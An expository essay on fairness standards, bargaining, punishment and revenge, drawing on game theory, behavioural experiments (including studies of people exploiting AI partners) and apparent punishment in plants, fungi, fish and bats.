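In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests a less risky way to be flexible. You should accept less than you think is fair only if the other agent also gets less than you think is fair for it. In his example, four rounds of cooperation give each agent 12, and four rounds of mutual defection give each 8. You think 12 each is fair, but the other agent sincerely thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. Accepting that split would reward agents for adopting standards that favor them. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent, because it would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

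A can apply this to the ten units by refusing B's proposal of five each a little more than a third of the time. B values five units at 10, so it averages just under 6.67 by insisting on them, slightly less than it would get on A's terms. A averages about 3.3, which is better than a permanent feud.

A reply to Yudkowsky's post proposes a less wasteful rule, under which each agent gets what the other considers fair for it. A would get 5 units, B would get 3.33, and the remaining 1.67 would go to nobody. Another commenter objected that under this rule an agent's standard affects only the other's payoff. B could halve what it considers fair for A without lowering its own payoff, so a spiteful or careless B might do so. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent loses some payoff with each step it takes away from the other's standard.

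### Where a shared standard could come from

Agents avoid these losses if they start with the same standard. Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* says focal points matter most where there are many strategies or many equilibria. Five units each is an obvious choice even for people who know nothing about each other's utilities.

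Which option stands out depends on how an agent represents its options. An agent that sees only utilities would notice 6.67 rather than 5. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) lists conventions that people use, such as choosing the central option or the extreme one. If A's possible shares are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units, the central option is 3 and the extreme one is 10. Two agents can therefore both look for a focal point and still choose different options.

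Evolution could produce a common standard without anyone looking for one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this with a game in which two players each demand a share of something. They get what they demand unless the demands add up to more than the whole, and then both get nothing. Suppose successful demands spread, and everyone already demands half. Demanding half then persists, because a newcomer who demands two thirds gets nothing and one who demands a third gets only a third.

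A population divided equally between players who demand a third and players who demand two thirds is also stable. The greedy players succeed only when they meet modest ones, which happens half the time, so both kinds average a third. A newcomer who demands half also succeeds only against modest players and averages a quarter. The population's starting mix determines which pattern emerges. Players who can see which group others belong to may also settle into demanding more from one group than from another, and *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* notes that real communities have persistent norms of this kind. Evolution can produce a shared standard that most people would call unfair.

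Binmore, whose 2005 book *Natural Justice* condenses his earlier two-volume work on the subject, also treats fairness as a device that evolved for choosing an equilibrium. He thinks people who judge what is fair are unconsciously working out what they would agree to if they didn't know which position they would occupy. This is John Rawls's "original position", which Rawls himself defended on moral grounds. Binmore argues that if an outside authority enforced the result, it would maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Early humans had no such authority, so he expects their fairness norms to have equalised weighted gains instead:

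(A's gain)/w_A = (B's gain)/w_B.

Binmore thinks that humans inherit the equation and that each culture sets the weights, much as all languages might share a deep structure and still differ. In the ten-unit example, equal weights give A 6.67 units. He expects the weights to drift in a stable setting until the result matches Nash's rule, which here means w_B = 2w_A and 5 units each. If he is right, fairness eventually leads to the same division that people would have reached by hard bargaining, and its main benefit is that they don't have to bargain.

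Binmore cites surviving hunter-gatherer societies, which tolerated no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that if people cared only about themselves, as Binmore assumes, such groups could have cooperated only if their members monitored one another very reliably, and then intuitions about justice would have given nobody an advantage. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) argues that the equilibria of the folk theorem are not dynamically stable with several players, and that moral rules are not solutions to a bargaining problem. Both objections concern how human fairness arose. Programs could still use a fairness rule to choose an equilibrium if their designers gave them the same rule.

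David Gauthier tried to derive the standard from rationality instead of evolution. In his 1986 account, each party first claims the most it could get from cooperating, and rational bargainers then keep the largest proportional concession as small as possible. A claims 10 and B claims 20, so each gives up half and they divide the units equally. He also excluded from the starting point anything one party had gained by making the other worse off. This protects weak agents more than Nash's rule does, but an agent that could seize nine units still needs a reason to bargain as if it couldn't.

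### Behaviour without obligation

These theories may explain why people divide things as they do without explaining why anyone should divide them that way. In Skyrms's game, a player who demands two thirds from someone who demands half gets nothing, but nobody in the model thinks the demand was wrong. *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000) argues that evolutionary accounts tend to explain very little about what morality is. On one plausible view, morality is tied to sanctions, and an account of justice would have to meet the resulting constraints. An agent could learn from the game which demands succeed, but not why people still condemn a greedy demand that has succeeded.

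Binmore accepts part of this. He denies that people have a natural duty to be just and assumes they will cheat whenever they benefit from it, so the only workable procedures are those that give nobody a reason to cheat. This may be enough for an agent that wants to predict retaliation, since it needs to know which standard others enforce, not whether they are right to enforce it.

Binmore also concedes that if we had evolved differently, we would have a different device for choosing equilibria. Intelligent aliens might therefore disagree with us more about rational play than about physics or chemistry. Physicists on both planets would study the same electrons, but a theory of rational play also needs criteria for what counts as a solution, and familiar criteria give strange answers in some games. In one such game, two people each secretly write a number from 0 to 100. Whoever writes the lower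 number receives that amount and the other receives nothing. If they tie, neither receives anything. The only equilibrium is for both to write 0, although 0 can never earn anything and almost any other number might.

The aliens would have to agree with us about the theorems. Given the same payoffs, they would find that permanent retaliation deters defection when δ is at least 1/2, and that rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change the division Nash's rule selects. Where they disagreed with us, it would be about which properties a division ought to have. Under Nash's rule, an agent can end up worse off because there is more to share. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids this, but removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the division it selects. Neither defect is a mathematical error, so proof alone wouldn't settle which one to accept.

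### Telling punishment from attack

Agents with different standards can limit the damage if each recognises what the other is punishing. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, studied groups whose members contributed to a shared good and could punish one another. When the good benefited some members more than others, there was more than one plausible rule for how much to contribute, and punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud.

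A raid does the same damage whether it is a punishment or an attack, so the victim has to work out what the raids depend on. Suppose one crew punishes fishing in deep water, raiding after 90% of deep-water trips and 10% of other trips. An aggressive crew raids half the time whatever its neighbours do. A raid after a deep-water trip is 1.8 times as likely from the punishing crew as from the aggressive one, and so is a quiet night after a shallow-water trip. If the victim observes three of each, the full set of observations is about 34 times as likely from a punishing crew as from an aggressive one. Once both crews retaliate every night, there are no more quiet nights, so this evidence disappears.

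This inference works only if the victim records what its neighbour is reacting to. Suppose half the victim's trips are in deep water, but it records only whether each trip was north or south of a headland. If depth is unrelated to the headland, it sees raids after half its trips on either side, just as it would with the aggressor, so it has some reason to hit back and none to change where it fishes. If 80% of its northern trips and 20% of its southern ones happen to be in deep water, it sees raids after 74% of its northern trips and 26% of its southern ones. It may then abandon the whole northern side, although its neighbour cared only about depth.

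The punisher can help the other side understand what it is being punished for by announcing the rule in terms the other side already uses, or by choosing a boundary both can see. Schelling thought that limits in war tend to settle on lines like rivers, or on "no gas" rather than "some gas", because both sides can tell when someone has crossed them. A prompt response also helps, because the punished side has fewer of its own acts to consider as the possible cause.

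Even a prompt and carefully chosen response can misfire if the two sides disagree about what happened. After the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, the United States struck North Vietnamese naval installations. Schelling, quoted in Delmar's *The Big Fist*, described the strike as a communication that the North Vietnamese and Chinese would receive "with high fidelity". North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August, but the strike was a response to a second attack, reported two days later, that almost certainly never took place. The North Vietnamese were therefore punished for something they knew they had not done.

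Proportion can show which offence a response answers, because a punisher has a reason to match the offence, whereas a thief takes whatever it can get. But the two sides need a common measure to match losses. Suppose A matches losses in units and B matches them in utility, with the payoffs from the ten-unit example. A takes one unit from B, and B loses 2 in utility. B then takes two units from A, so A also loses 2. A takes two units back, B loses 4, and B takes four units in return. The amounts double with each exchange, although each side believes it is returning what it received.

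A punisher can also show its purpose by stopping when the other side changes its behaviour. The victim can test for this without any concept of punishment, by giving up one practice at a time and watching whether the raids stop, but it must be able to control its own side. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces passages in which Schelling notes that the United States wanted Japan to keep a government that could order its soldiers in the Pacific to surrender.

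The test distinguishes a punisher from an indiscriminate attacker, but not from an extorter, because the crew that collected tribute would also stop raiding if its victim complied. To tell a punisher from an extorter, the victim needs its own standard for judging the division that the raids enforce.

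## What human revenge and fairness add to the strategy

An agent that retaliates only to change what others do should stop once retaliation can no longer do so, and it should stay out of quarrels in which it has no stake. People often do neither, giving up money to punish strangers they will never meet again and sometimes people who will never find out. Human behaviour in these cases departs from the calculations in the earlier sections, and another kind of mind might not share these departures.

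### Paying to punish strangers

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into anonymous groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a group project. Every token contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them. Each member ended with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed anything. A free-rider among three full contributors ended with 44.

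In half of the rounds, members then saw what the others had contributed and could spend 1 token to take 3 from any other member. The researchers formed new groups after every round. As Elster (2005) points out, no subject met another more than once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for punishing.

An agent that wanted only tokens would never spend them on punishing others, and if it expected the others to be like itself, it would not fear punishment either. Yet more than 80% of the students punished someone at least once in six rounds. In about three quarters of the punishments, a member who had contributed more than average punished one who had contributed less. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) reports that cooperation flourished when members could punish defectors and typically broke down when they couldn't.

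Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. According to *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments*, participants who imagined playing the game felt more anger towards cheaters than towards cooperators. This evidence is weak because the participants only imagined the game, but later work is stronger. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) cites experiments in which people punished more often after being made angry.

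The punishers could still have been trying to benefit other people, since a free-rider who loses 3 tokens may contribute more to the next group, whose members the punisher will never meet. Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak tried to remove this motive by holding the punishment back until all the rounds were over. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people punished about as much as before. But the free-riders did eventually learn that they had been punished, and they might have behaved better outside the laboratory as a result.

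### Punishment that its target never discovers

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, closed this gap with a three-player trust game. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a whole number from 2 to 6, and the trustee then sent back 0%, 25% or 50% of what one of the two had entrusted. A computer decided how much the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff by twice the amount spent.

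In the open condition, the trustee learned by letter whether the punisher had reduced the payoff and by how much. In the hidden condition, the trustee received no letter and could not detect a reduction from the final sum, because the trustee did not know how much money had come in or how much the computer had sent back. In a third condition, the computer made all the trustee's decisions. The three conditions separate three possible motives for punishing a trustee more for sending back nothing than for sending back half.

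| Motive | Open | Hidden | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring later breaches | Yes | No | No |
| Making the offender suffer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disliking the difference in payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 111 men who played the punisher each played 54 games, always with different partners, after passing a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment. They punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden. They also punished trustees more when they had chosen to send back nothing than when the computer had made that choice for them. They punished unfair trustees more often and more heavily when the punishment was open, so they also valued sending the trustee a message.

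The same pattern appeared when the trustee had cheated only the bystander, although the men then punished less often and spent less. The evidence for this is a little weaker because the difference in hidden spending between fair and unfair trustees fell just short of statistical significance. All the punishers were men, and their average age was 23, so the effects may differ in size for other people. Still, some of them paid to punish even when it could change nothing, and even when they were not the victim.

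The men explained their own behavior differently. On a five-point scale, they rated retribution motives at 1.75 on average and deterrence motives at 3.06. Those who claimed to want deterrence spent more on open than on hidden punishment, but how strongly a man claimed to want retribution was unrelated to his behavior.

The psychologist Kevin Carlsmith and his colleagues had found a similar mismatch in judgments about imaginary crimes. People often say that punishment should prevent future crimes, but the sentences they choose depend more on how serious the crime was than on how likely the offender is to do it again, as Crockett and colleagues note in their review of this work. An agent that wanted deterrence would do the opposite, like the calculating B in the theft example. Someone who predicted human punishment from what people say about it would therefore give too much weight to the risk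 of another crime and too little to the seriousness of the first.

People also misjudge how revenge will make them feel, so they can seek it even when it won't satisfy them. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people who had punished a free-rider felt worse afterward than people who had no chance to, although both groups expected punishment to make them feel better.

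### Disliking an unequal split

Part of the departure from self-interest is easy to write as a payoff. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike having less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike having more. For two people, where i receives x_i and j receives x_j, i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0).

The number α measures how much i dislikes being behind, and β how much i dislikes being ahead. If both are zero, i cares only about money.

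In an ultimatum game over 10 units, suppose the proposer offers s, which is less than half. The responder would be 10 − 2s behind, so accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects when

s < 10α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, the responder rejects any offer below 10/3, or about 3.33. With α = 1/3 the limit is 2, and it stays below 5 however large α becomes. According to Fehr and Henrich, responders in industrialised societies very probably reject offers below 20% of the sum, which implies an α above 1/3 for most of them. Raising the stakes changes little, even in an Indonesian study where the sum was worth three months' income.

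The formula also covers paying to punish. If i is behind and spends 1 token to destroy r of j's tokens, the gap shrinks by r − 1, so punishing is worthwhile when α(r − 1) > 1. This requires α > 1/2 if each token spent destroys 3, and α > 1 if it destroys 2, so someone with α = 0.7 would punish only in the first case.

A program could maximise this utility without a concept of justice, and it would reject a low offer even in a game that nobody would ever hear about. A proposer who knew its α would offer it 3.33 instead of almost nothing, for the same reason that a visibly angry B is safer from theft. But because the formula contains only the final amounts, the program would respond to a computer's split exactly as it would to a person's, unlike the men in Zurich. To imitate them, it would also have to track who chose the split and what else they could have chosen.

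### What revenge may have evolved to do

Natural selection can favour a motive for its effects even if the person who has it doesn't think about them. In *Cognitive Systems for Revenge and Forgiveness* (2013), Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argue that revenge evolved because it discouraged others from harming the avenger again, and that forgiveness evolved alongside it because a feud can destroy a relationship whose value outweighs the harm of the offence. They expect people to forgive when the relationship is valuable and the offender seems unlikely to repeat the harm. In *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), McCullough hopes that institutions could satisfy the desire for revenge in other ways once people recognise that its function is deterrence.

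Remorse matters in this account, whereas generous tit for tat forgives at a fixed rate regardless of it. An apology is evidence about what the offender will do next. If it leads B to think another theft is unlikely, hitting back can't lower the chance of one by much, so it is less likely to be worthwhile. A calculating agent could treat apologies this way if it could tell which were sincere.

The account also explains bystanders' punishment as self-interested. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that when people didn't know how someone would treat them, they inferred it from how that person treated others, and punished accordingly. When they did know, they based their punishment on that instead. Bystanders who punish may therefore be reacting to a threat to themselves rather than acting impartially.

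Hidden punishment is harder to reconcile with deterrence. One answer is that a desire to hurt offenders worked well enough in small groups where victims and offenders kept meeting, but misfires in a laboratory. Fehr and Henrich reject this because a misfiring instinct should produce the same behavior whether or not people will meet again, and subjects clearly behave differently. In one set of experiments with punishment, people contributed 95% of their tokens when the group stayed together and between 60% and 70% when they met only once.

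Their evidence rules out an instinct that ignores the future, but not one that responds to it only partly. Wrongly assuming that an attacker won't return is also much more harmful than wrongly assuming that it will. In the earlier case, hitting back lowered B's payoff by 1 and raised it by 7.2 through fewer later attacks. B should then hit back whenever it thinks the chance of meeting A again is above 1/7.2, or about 14%. Even if B is 80% sure it will never meet A again, it still does better on average by hitting back, and an observer who knew that they would never meet again would take this for pure revenge.

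This can't explain hidden punishment as a calculation, because the punishers in Zurich knew that the trustee would never find out. But Crockett and colleagues point out that punishment has another possible function in many evolutionary models, where it leaves non-cooperators with fewer descendants whether or not they know why they are worse off.

### Detecting cheaters

To retaliate against cheating, an agent first has to notice it. Cosmides and Tooby (1989), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part II*, observe that in most natural exchanges one side has to wait for the other to reciprocate. If you rescue a neighbour from an attack, the neighbour can return the favour only when you are in danger, and hunters who both made a kill on the same day gain nothing by swapping meat. A tendency to help everyone indiscriminately would have died out under these conditions. Cosmides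 and Tooby conclude that humans must have evolved the ability to detect cheating and a tendency to be provoked by it, along with the ability to recognise individuals, remember past dealings and estimate what others value.

They tested the idea with a well-known reasoning puzzle. People see a rule, such as "if a man eats cassava root, he has a tattoo on his face", and four cards. Each card describes one man, with what he eats on one side and whether he has a tattoo on the other. The visible sides show cassava root, another food, a tattoo and no tattoo. Finding out whether anyone breaks the rule requires turning over the "cassava root" and "no tattoo" cards. Only about one person in five chooses those two cards when the rule describes an unfamiliar tribe. When the story makes cassava root a prized food that only tattooed men may eat, about three quarters choose correctly.

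To check whether people were simply reasoning more carefully about a more interesting story, Cosmides reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root". The logically correct choices were now the cards showing the tattoo and the other food. Most people still chose the cards showing cassava root and no tattoo, which would reveal cheating but are wrong for the reversed rule. Other psychologists attribute the results to a general skill at reasoning about permissions and duties, or to the way each story makes certain cards seem relevant, so the evidence for a specialised mental system remains disputed.

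On either interpretation, people were looking for someone who took a benefit without meeting its condition. A program could run the same check if it had a list of benefits and conditions, but that list has to come from a fairness standard. The check applies to lobster as well as to cassava root because it depends on benefits and conditions rather than on particular goods.

### How often people punish outside the laboratory

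The experiments show that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them a cheap and safe way to do it. Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), distinguishes a narrow reading, on which the experiments measure a motive, from a wide reading, on which they reproduce what keeps people cooperating in everyday life. He accepts that the experiments may be useful for measurement, but finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Historical communities, he argues, typically relied on institutions that coordinated punishment, reduced the burden on those who punished, and gave people longer to benefit from cooperating.

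Rare punishment doesn't settle whether fear of it sustains cooperation, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. A society in which everyone feared their neighbours' anger could look as peaceful to an anthropologist as one in which nobody was inclined to punish and people cooperated for some other reason. To tell the two apart, field researchers need to observe what happens after someone fails to cooperate.

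Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) staged norm violations at the two largest railway stations in Cologne for *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*. An actor dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish near a passenger standing alone. Of 404 passengers, 59 told the actor to pick it up or expressed disapproval. The proportion was nearly the same for the cup (14.9%) and the bag (14.4%), although passengers in a separate survey considered the bag worse and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. In laboratory games with a similar population, people spent at least 2.25 times as much on punishing large violations as on small ones.

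Fear of the offender's reaction may explain much of the difference, since Fehr and Gächter's free-riders had no way to hit back. Among survey respondents who would have been bothered by the litter but would have said nothing, 54% of those asked about the cup and 67% of those asked about the bag gave this fear as their reason.

Passengers were more willing to punish the actor when they could do it safely, by withholding help. In half of the trials, she dropped some books a few seconds after the litter. Only about 12% of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 43% in an earlier study, at the same station, in which she had not littered. The size of the offence again made almost no difference.

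These results support the narrow reading better than the wide one. Strangers punish offenders in the street, but they prefer methods that demand little of them and don't respond more strongly to larger offences, so they provide little extra deterrence against those. A program trained only on laboratory punishment games would predict far more confrontation than occurs on a railway platform.

### Differences between societies

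Most of the early experiments used students in rich countries. From the late 1990s, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers often offered 15% and responders almost always accepted. Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half.

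Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits the Machiguenga if their α is close to zero, but it fits the Au and Gnau badly. Under the formula, a responder rejects 7 units out of 10 only if 7 − 4β is negative, which requires a β above 1.75. Such a person would throw away money just to avoid being ahead. The researchers suggested instead that people in these societies gain status by giving, and that accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. On this account, the responder is thinking about a later obligation, although the experiment created none.

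*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) compared 15 populations. Some people in every population paid to punish, and they were more willing to do so as the division of money became less equal. The amount of punishment varied greatly, and populations that punished more also gave more away. The willingness to punish unequal divisions therefore seems to be widespread, while its strength depends on where people grew up.

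Whom people punish also varies from city to city. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a version of the group-project game in 16 cities, including Boston, Copenhagen and Riyadh. They recruited upper- and middle-class university students in every city to compare similar people, according to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*. The students played anonymously in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they punished free-riders about as heavily as they punished members who had contributed more than they had. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

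Some of this punishment may have been revenge. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a punished free-rider could guess that a high contributor was responsible and retaliate. Such punishment was more common where people condemned tax evasion and fare dodging less strongly. Crockett and colleagues saw a little of it too, when their punishers spent money against trustees who had sent back half. They spent no more when the trustee would find out, so they seem to have wanted to harm the trustee rather than send a message.

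An agent trained to expect punishment only for selfishness would misread these groups. Contributing 18 tokens could protect a player from punishment in one city and lead to it in another, even though the payoffs and the means of punishing were the same in every city.

### People with weak moral emotions

If reciprocity depended on guilt and sympathy, people who feel little of either should be bad at it. Psychopathic traits include callousness, lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate others. James Rilling and colleagues (2007) had 30 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Those who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy, particularly the men, defected more often and were less likely to keep cooperating once both players had begun to. Andreas Mokros and colleagues (2008) found that psychopathic offenders from a secure hospital played more competitively and earned more than healthy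 volunteers.

Results conflict on whether people with more psychopathic traits accept more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira (2010) found that students with more of these traits did, as a player who cared only about money would. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2010) found that one group of psychopathic prisoners rejected more unfair offers than other prisoners.

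These samples are small, and students with high scores on a questionnaire may have little in common with violent offenders. Psychopathy is also a poor model of a mind without human motives. It often comes with impulsiveness, which acts like a low δ, and people who feel little guilt can still be quick to anger. The prisoners who rejected low offers may have lacked sympathy for the proposer but resented a bad deal as much as anyone. The results suggest that moral emotion helps people keep cooperating when they could profit by stopping, but they don't show how well a patient agent with neither guilt nor anger would do.

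### Partners that are machines

People feel moral emotions more strongly toward some partners than others. *Algorithm Exploitation* (Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which participants played social dilemmas with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and took advantage of it more.

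Participants predicted the same behavior from human and nonhuman partners but were less willing to exploit the human. In a single game, a selfish player would exploit a cooperative partner of either kind, and a player who cared only about the partner's likely move would treat the two alike. The participants' extra restraint toward the human therefore came from something beyond the expectation of cooperation, perhaps guilt or a sense of owing a person something in return.

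How readily people exploit artificial agents may depend on culture. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies Across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared players in the United States and Japan. The American players exploited artificial agents more than they exploited people, while the Japanese players treated the two much more alike. Two countries are too few to show what causes the difference.

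Incentives can replace some of the missing obligation. Kinga Makovi and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated group-project game with partners they believed were either humans or machines. The players cooperated less with supposed machines. Letting players only reward or only punish one another raised cooperation with supposed machines but did not close the gap. When players could do both, they cooperated with supposed machines as much as with supposed humans.

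## Reciprocity and punishment in other living things

Axelrod and Hamilton argued that an organism could follow a conditional strategy without a brain. Biologists have looked for reciprocity and punishment in plants, fish, bats and apes. They have found behaviour that resembles both, though a simpler explanation is usually also plausible.

### Soybeans and their bacteria

Legumes such as soybeans and peas house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen gas into ammonia that the plant needs, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. Several strains usually live on the same plant, so a strain that fixed nothing could live off a plant that the other strains kept healthy. Legumes cannot reliably keep such strains out of their roots.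 If a plant treated all its nodules alike, natural selection would favour bacteria that did very little for it.

In 2003, Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans treat bacteria that fix nitrogen differently from bacteria that don't. They used normally nitrogen-fixing bacteria, which live in nodules on the plant's roots, and replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen. This cut fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. Preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. Within two days, the affected nodules also contained less oxygen and were less permeable to it, so the plant may have been restricting their oxygen supply.

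A nitrogen shortage in the bacteria themselves seems an unlikely explanation, because the researchers estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment. The experiment also assumes that soybeans can't measure the nitrogen in the air around a nodule. If they can, they might be responding to that and not to what the nodule delivers.

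If that assumption is right, the soybeans penalised bacteria whose behaviour had not changed. The bacteria in the affected nodules belonged to the same strain as the others, and only the air around them differed. Soybeans make no allowance for such circumstances, whereas a lobster crew might go easier on neighbours who hauled up the wrong traps in fog.

### Punishment or thrift

Closing an unproductive nodule also saves the plant resources. Suppose maintaining a nodule uses 3 units of the plant's resources, and a good nodule returns nitrogen worth 5 units while a useless one returns nothing. Closing the useless nodule saves 3 units immediately, even if it doesn't affect how other bacteria behave. Unlike B in the theft example, the plant doesn't need anger or a commitment, because closing the nodule is already its best option.

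The economist Glen Weyl and three biologists raised this objection in *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (Pierce, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010). The paper distinguishes costly punishment that evolved to deal with cheats from a feedback in which whatever harms the host also harms its partner. In their model, costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from nothing. They concluded that the published results on legumes fitted the feedback rather than punishment.

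The two explanations predict different responses to fertiliser. If the soil already supplies nitrogen, the nitrogen from a good nodule might be worth only 2 units to the plant, less than the 3 it uses to maintain the nodule. A plant that merely economises would then close the nodule even though its bacteria were still working, while a plant that punished cheats would have no reason to. In *Reply to Kiers et al* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2011), the same four researchers give this closure as the prediction of the feedback account, and add that showing that cheats suffer is not enough to establish punishment.

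In *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) write that legumes typically put less into their nodules when soil nitrogen rises, although some species are exceptions. The researchers gave bean plants a mediocre strain of rhizobia on one half of the roots and a more efficient strain on the other. Adding nitrate eliminated the difference in nodule size between the strains, which is easier to explain as the plant saving resources than as punishment. However, *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus* (Regus, Gano and colleagues, 2014) reports that fertiliser did not alter sanctions in a wild relative of the bean.

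These results conflict less than they appear to. Oono and colleagues point out that studies in which plants still imposed sanctions when fertilised typically compared nitrogen-fixing strains with one that fixed none. A nodule that fixes nothing wastes the plant's resources however scarce nitrogen is, so both explanations predict that the plant will cut it off. Mediocre strains, which fix some nitrogen, provide a better test of the two explanations.

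*Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a strain that fixed nitrogen at about 30% of the normal rate. Some plants received this intermediate strain with a normal one, and others received it with a strain that fixed nothing. After 28 days, the intermediate strain's nodules contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells on plants that also had the normal strain. The intermediate bacteria were genetically identical in both groups, so the peas sanctioned them only when a better strain was present, rather than whenever they fell below a fixed standard.

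Peas can also penalise good bacteria that share a nodule with bad ones. When a normal strain shared a nodule with a strain that fixed no nitrogen, both fared equally badly. The plant responded to the nodule's total output, which keeps a useless strain from benefiting from the work of a productive one.

Some researchers who use the term "sanctions" accept that the harm is a side effect. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) describe plants as directing resources to the partners that benefit them most, and call the lower success of uncooperative partners a by-product. Whether or not the harm is a side effect, the plant harms partners that harm it, and this helps to stop cheats from spreading. None of these experiments includes a case in which the plant gives something up to inflict the harm, which researchers would need to show that the response evolved because it harms cheats.

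### Trade between plants and fungi

Many plants also give carbohydrates to fungi that grow on their roots and receive nutrients such as phosphorus in return. A plant can have several fungal partners and a fungus can connect to several roots, so either side can favour some partners over others. *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments that varied how much each side provided. Plants gave more carbohydrates to the best fungal partners, and fungi transferred more nutrients only to roots that supplied more carbohydrates. Kiers and colleagues concluded that neither side could enslave the other.

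This resembles tit for tat, but neither partner needs memory, since each can respond to what it is receiving now. The exchange can also be stable without choice among partners. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, one plant and one fungus maintain their exchange because a change that harms either of them also harms the other. This result doesn't settle the harder case of several fungi on one plant, where a fungus that provides little can benefit from what the others provide.

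### Animals that punish

In a 1995 review, Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker argued that biologists had studied the exchange of favours for years but had largely ignored the exchange of harm. They described animals attacking group members that acted against their interests, and argued that this punishment could make the victims less likely to repeat the behaviour. Animals use punishment to maintain dominance, discourage cheats, discipline their young and control mates.

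*Human and nonhuman norms* gives examples from birds. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and may destroy the nest if the owner rejects the egg. Female southern masked weavers destroy inadequate nests built by courting males. The cowbird's behaviour is like extortion, because it harms a bird that was only protecting its nest.

Aggression can bring an animal food or rank immediately, so an attack after an offence need not be punishment. The evidence for punishment is stronger if the attack changes what the target does next and the attacker gains from this change. In 2010, Nichola Raihani, Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary looked for such evidence in cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. Cleaners prefer to eat the client's mucus, but the client may leave if they do. If a male and a female are cleaning the same client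 and the female's bite drives it away, the male loses his meal too.

In the laboratory, experimenters replaced the clients with plates of food. Fish flakes stood for parasites, and prawn, which the cleaners preferred, stood for mucus. The experimenters took the plate away when a fish ate prawn. Males chased females that had eaten prawn, and the females then ate less of it, which left the males with more to eat.

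Raihani and colleagues called this third-party punishment because the female cheats the client. But the male also loses food, so he has a much more direct interest than a bystander who gives something up to punish a stranger. He could simply be attacking a smaller fish whose bite has just ended his meal. The female only has to learn that eating prawn leads to a chase. The client gets better service even if neither fish understands what a client is owed.

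### Help that comes back

A vampire bat that fails to find blood at night may get some from a roost-mate, which regurgitates part of its own meal. Close relatives have a genetic reason to help each other, but unrelated bats share food too. Sceptics suggested that these bats mistake each other for kin, or give food to stop a hungry companion from pestering them.

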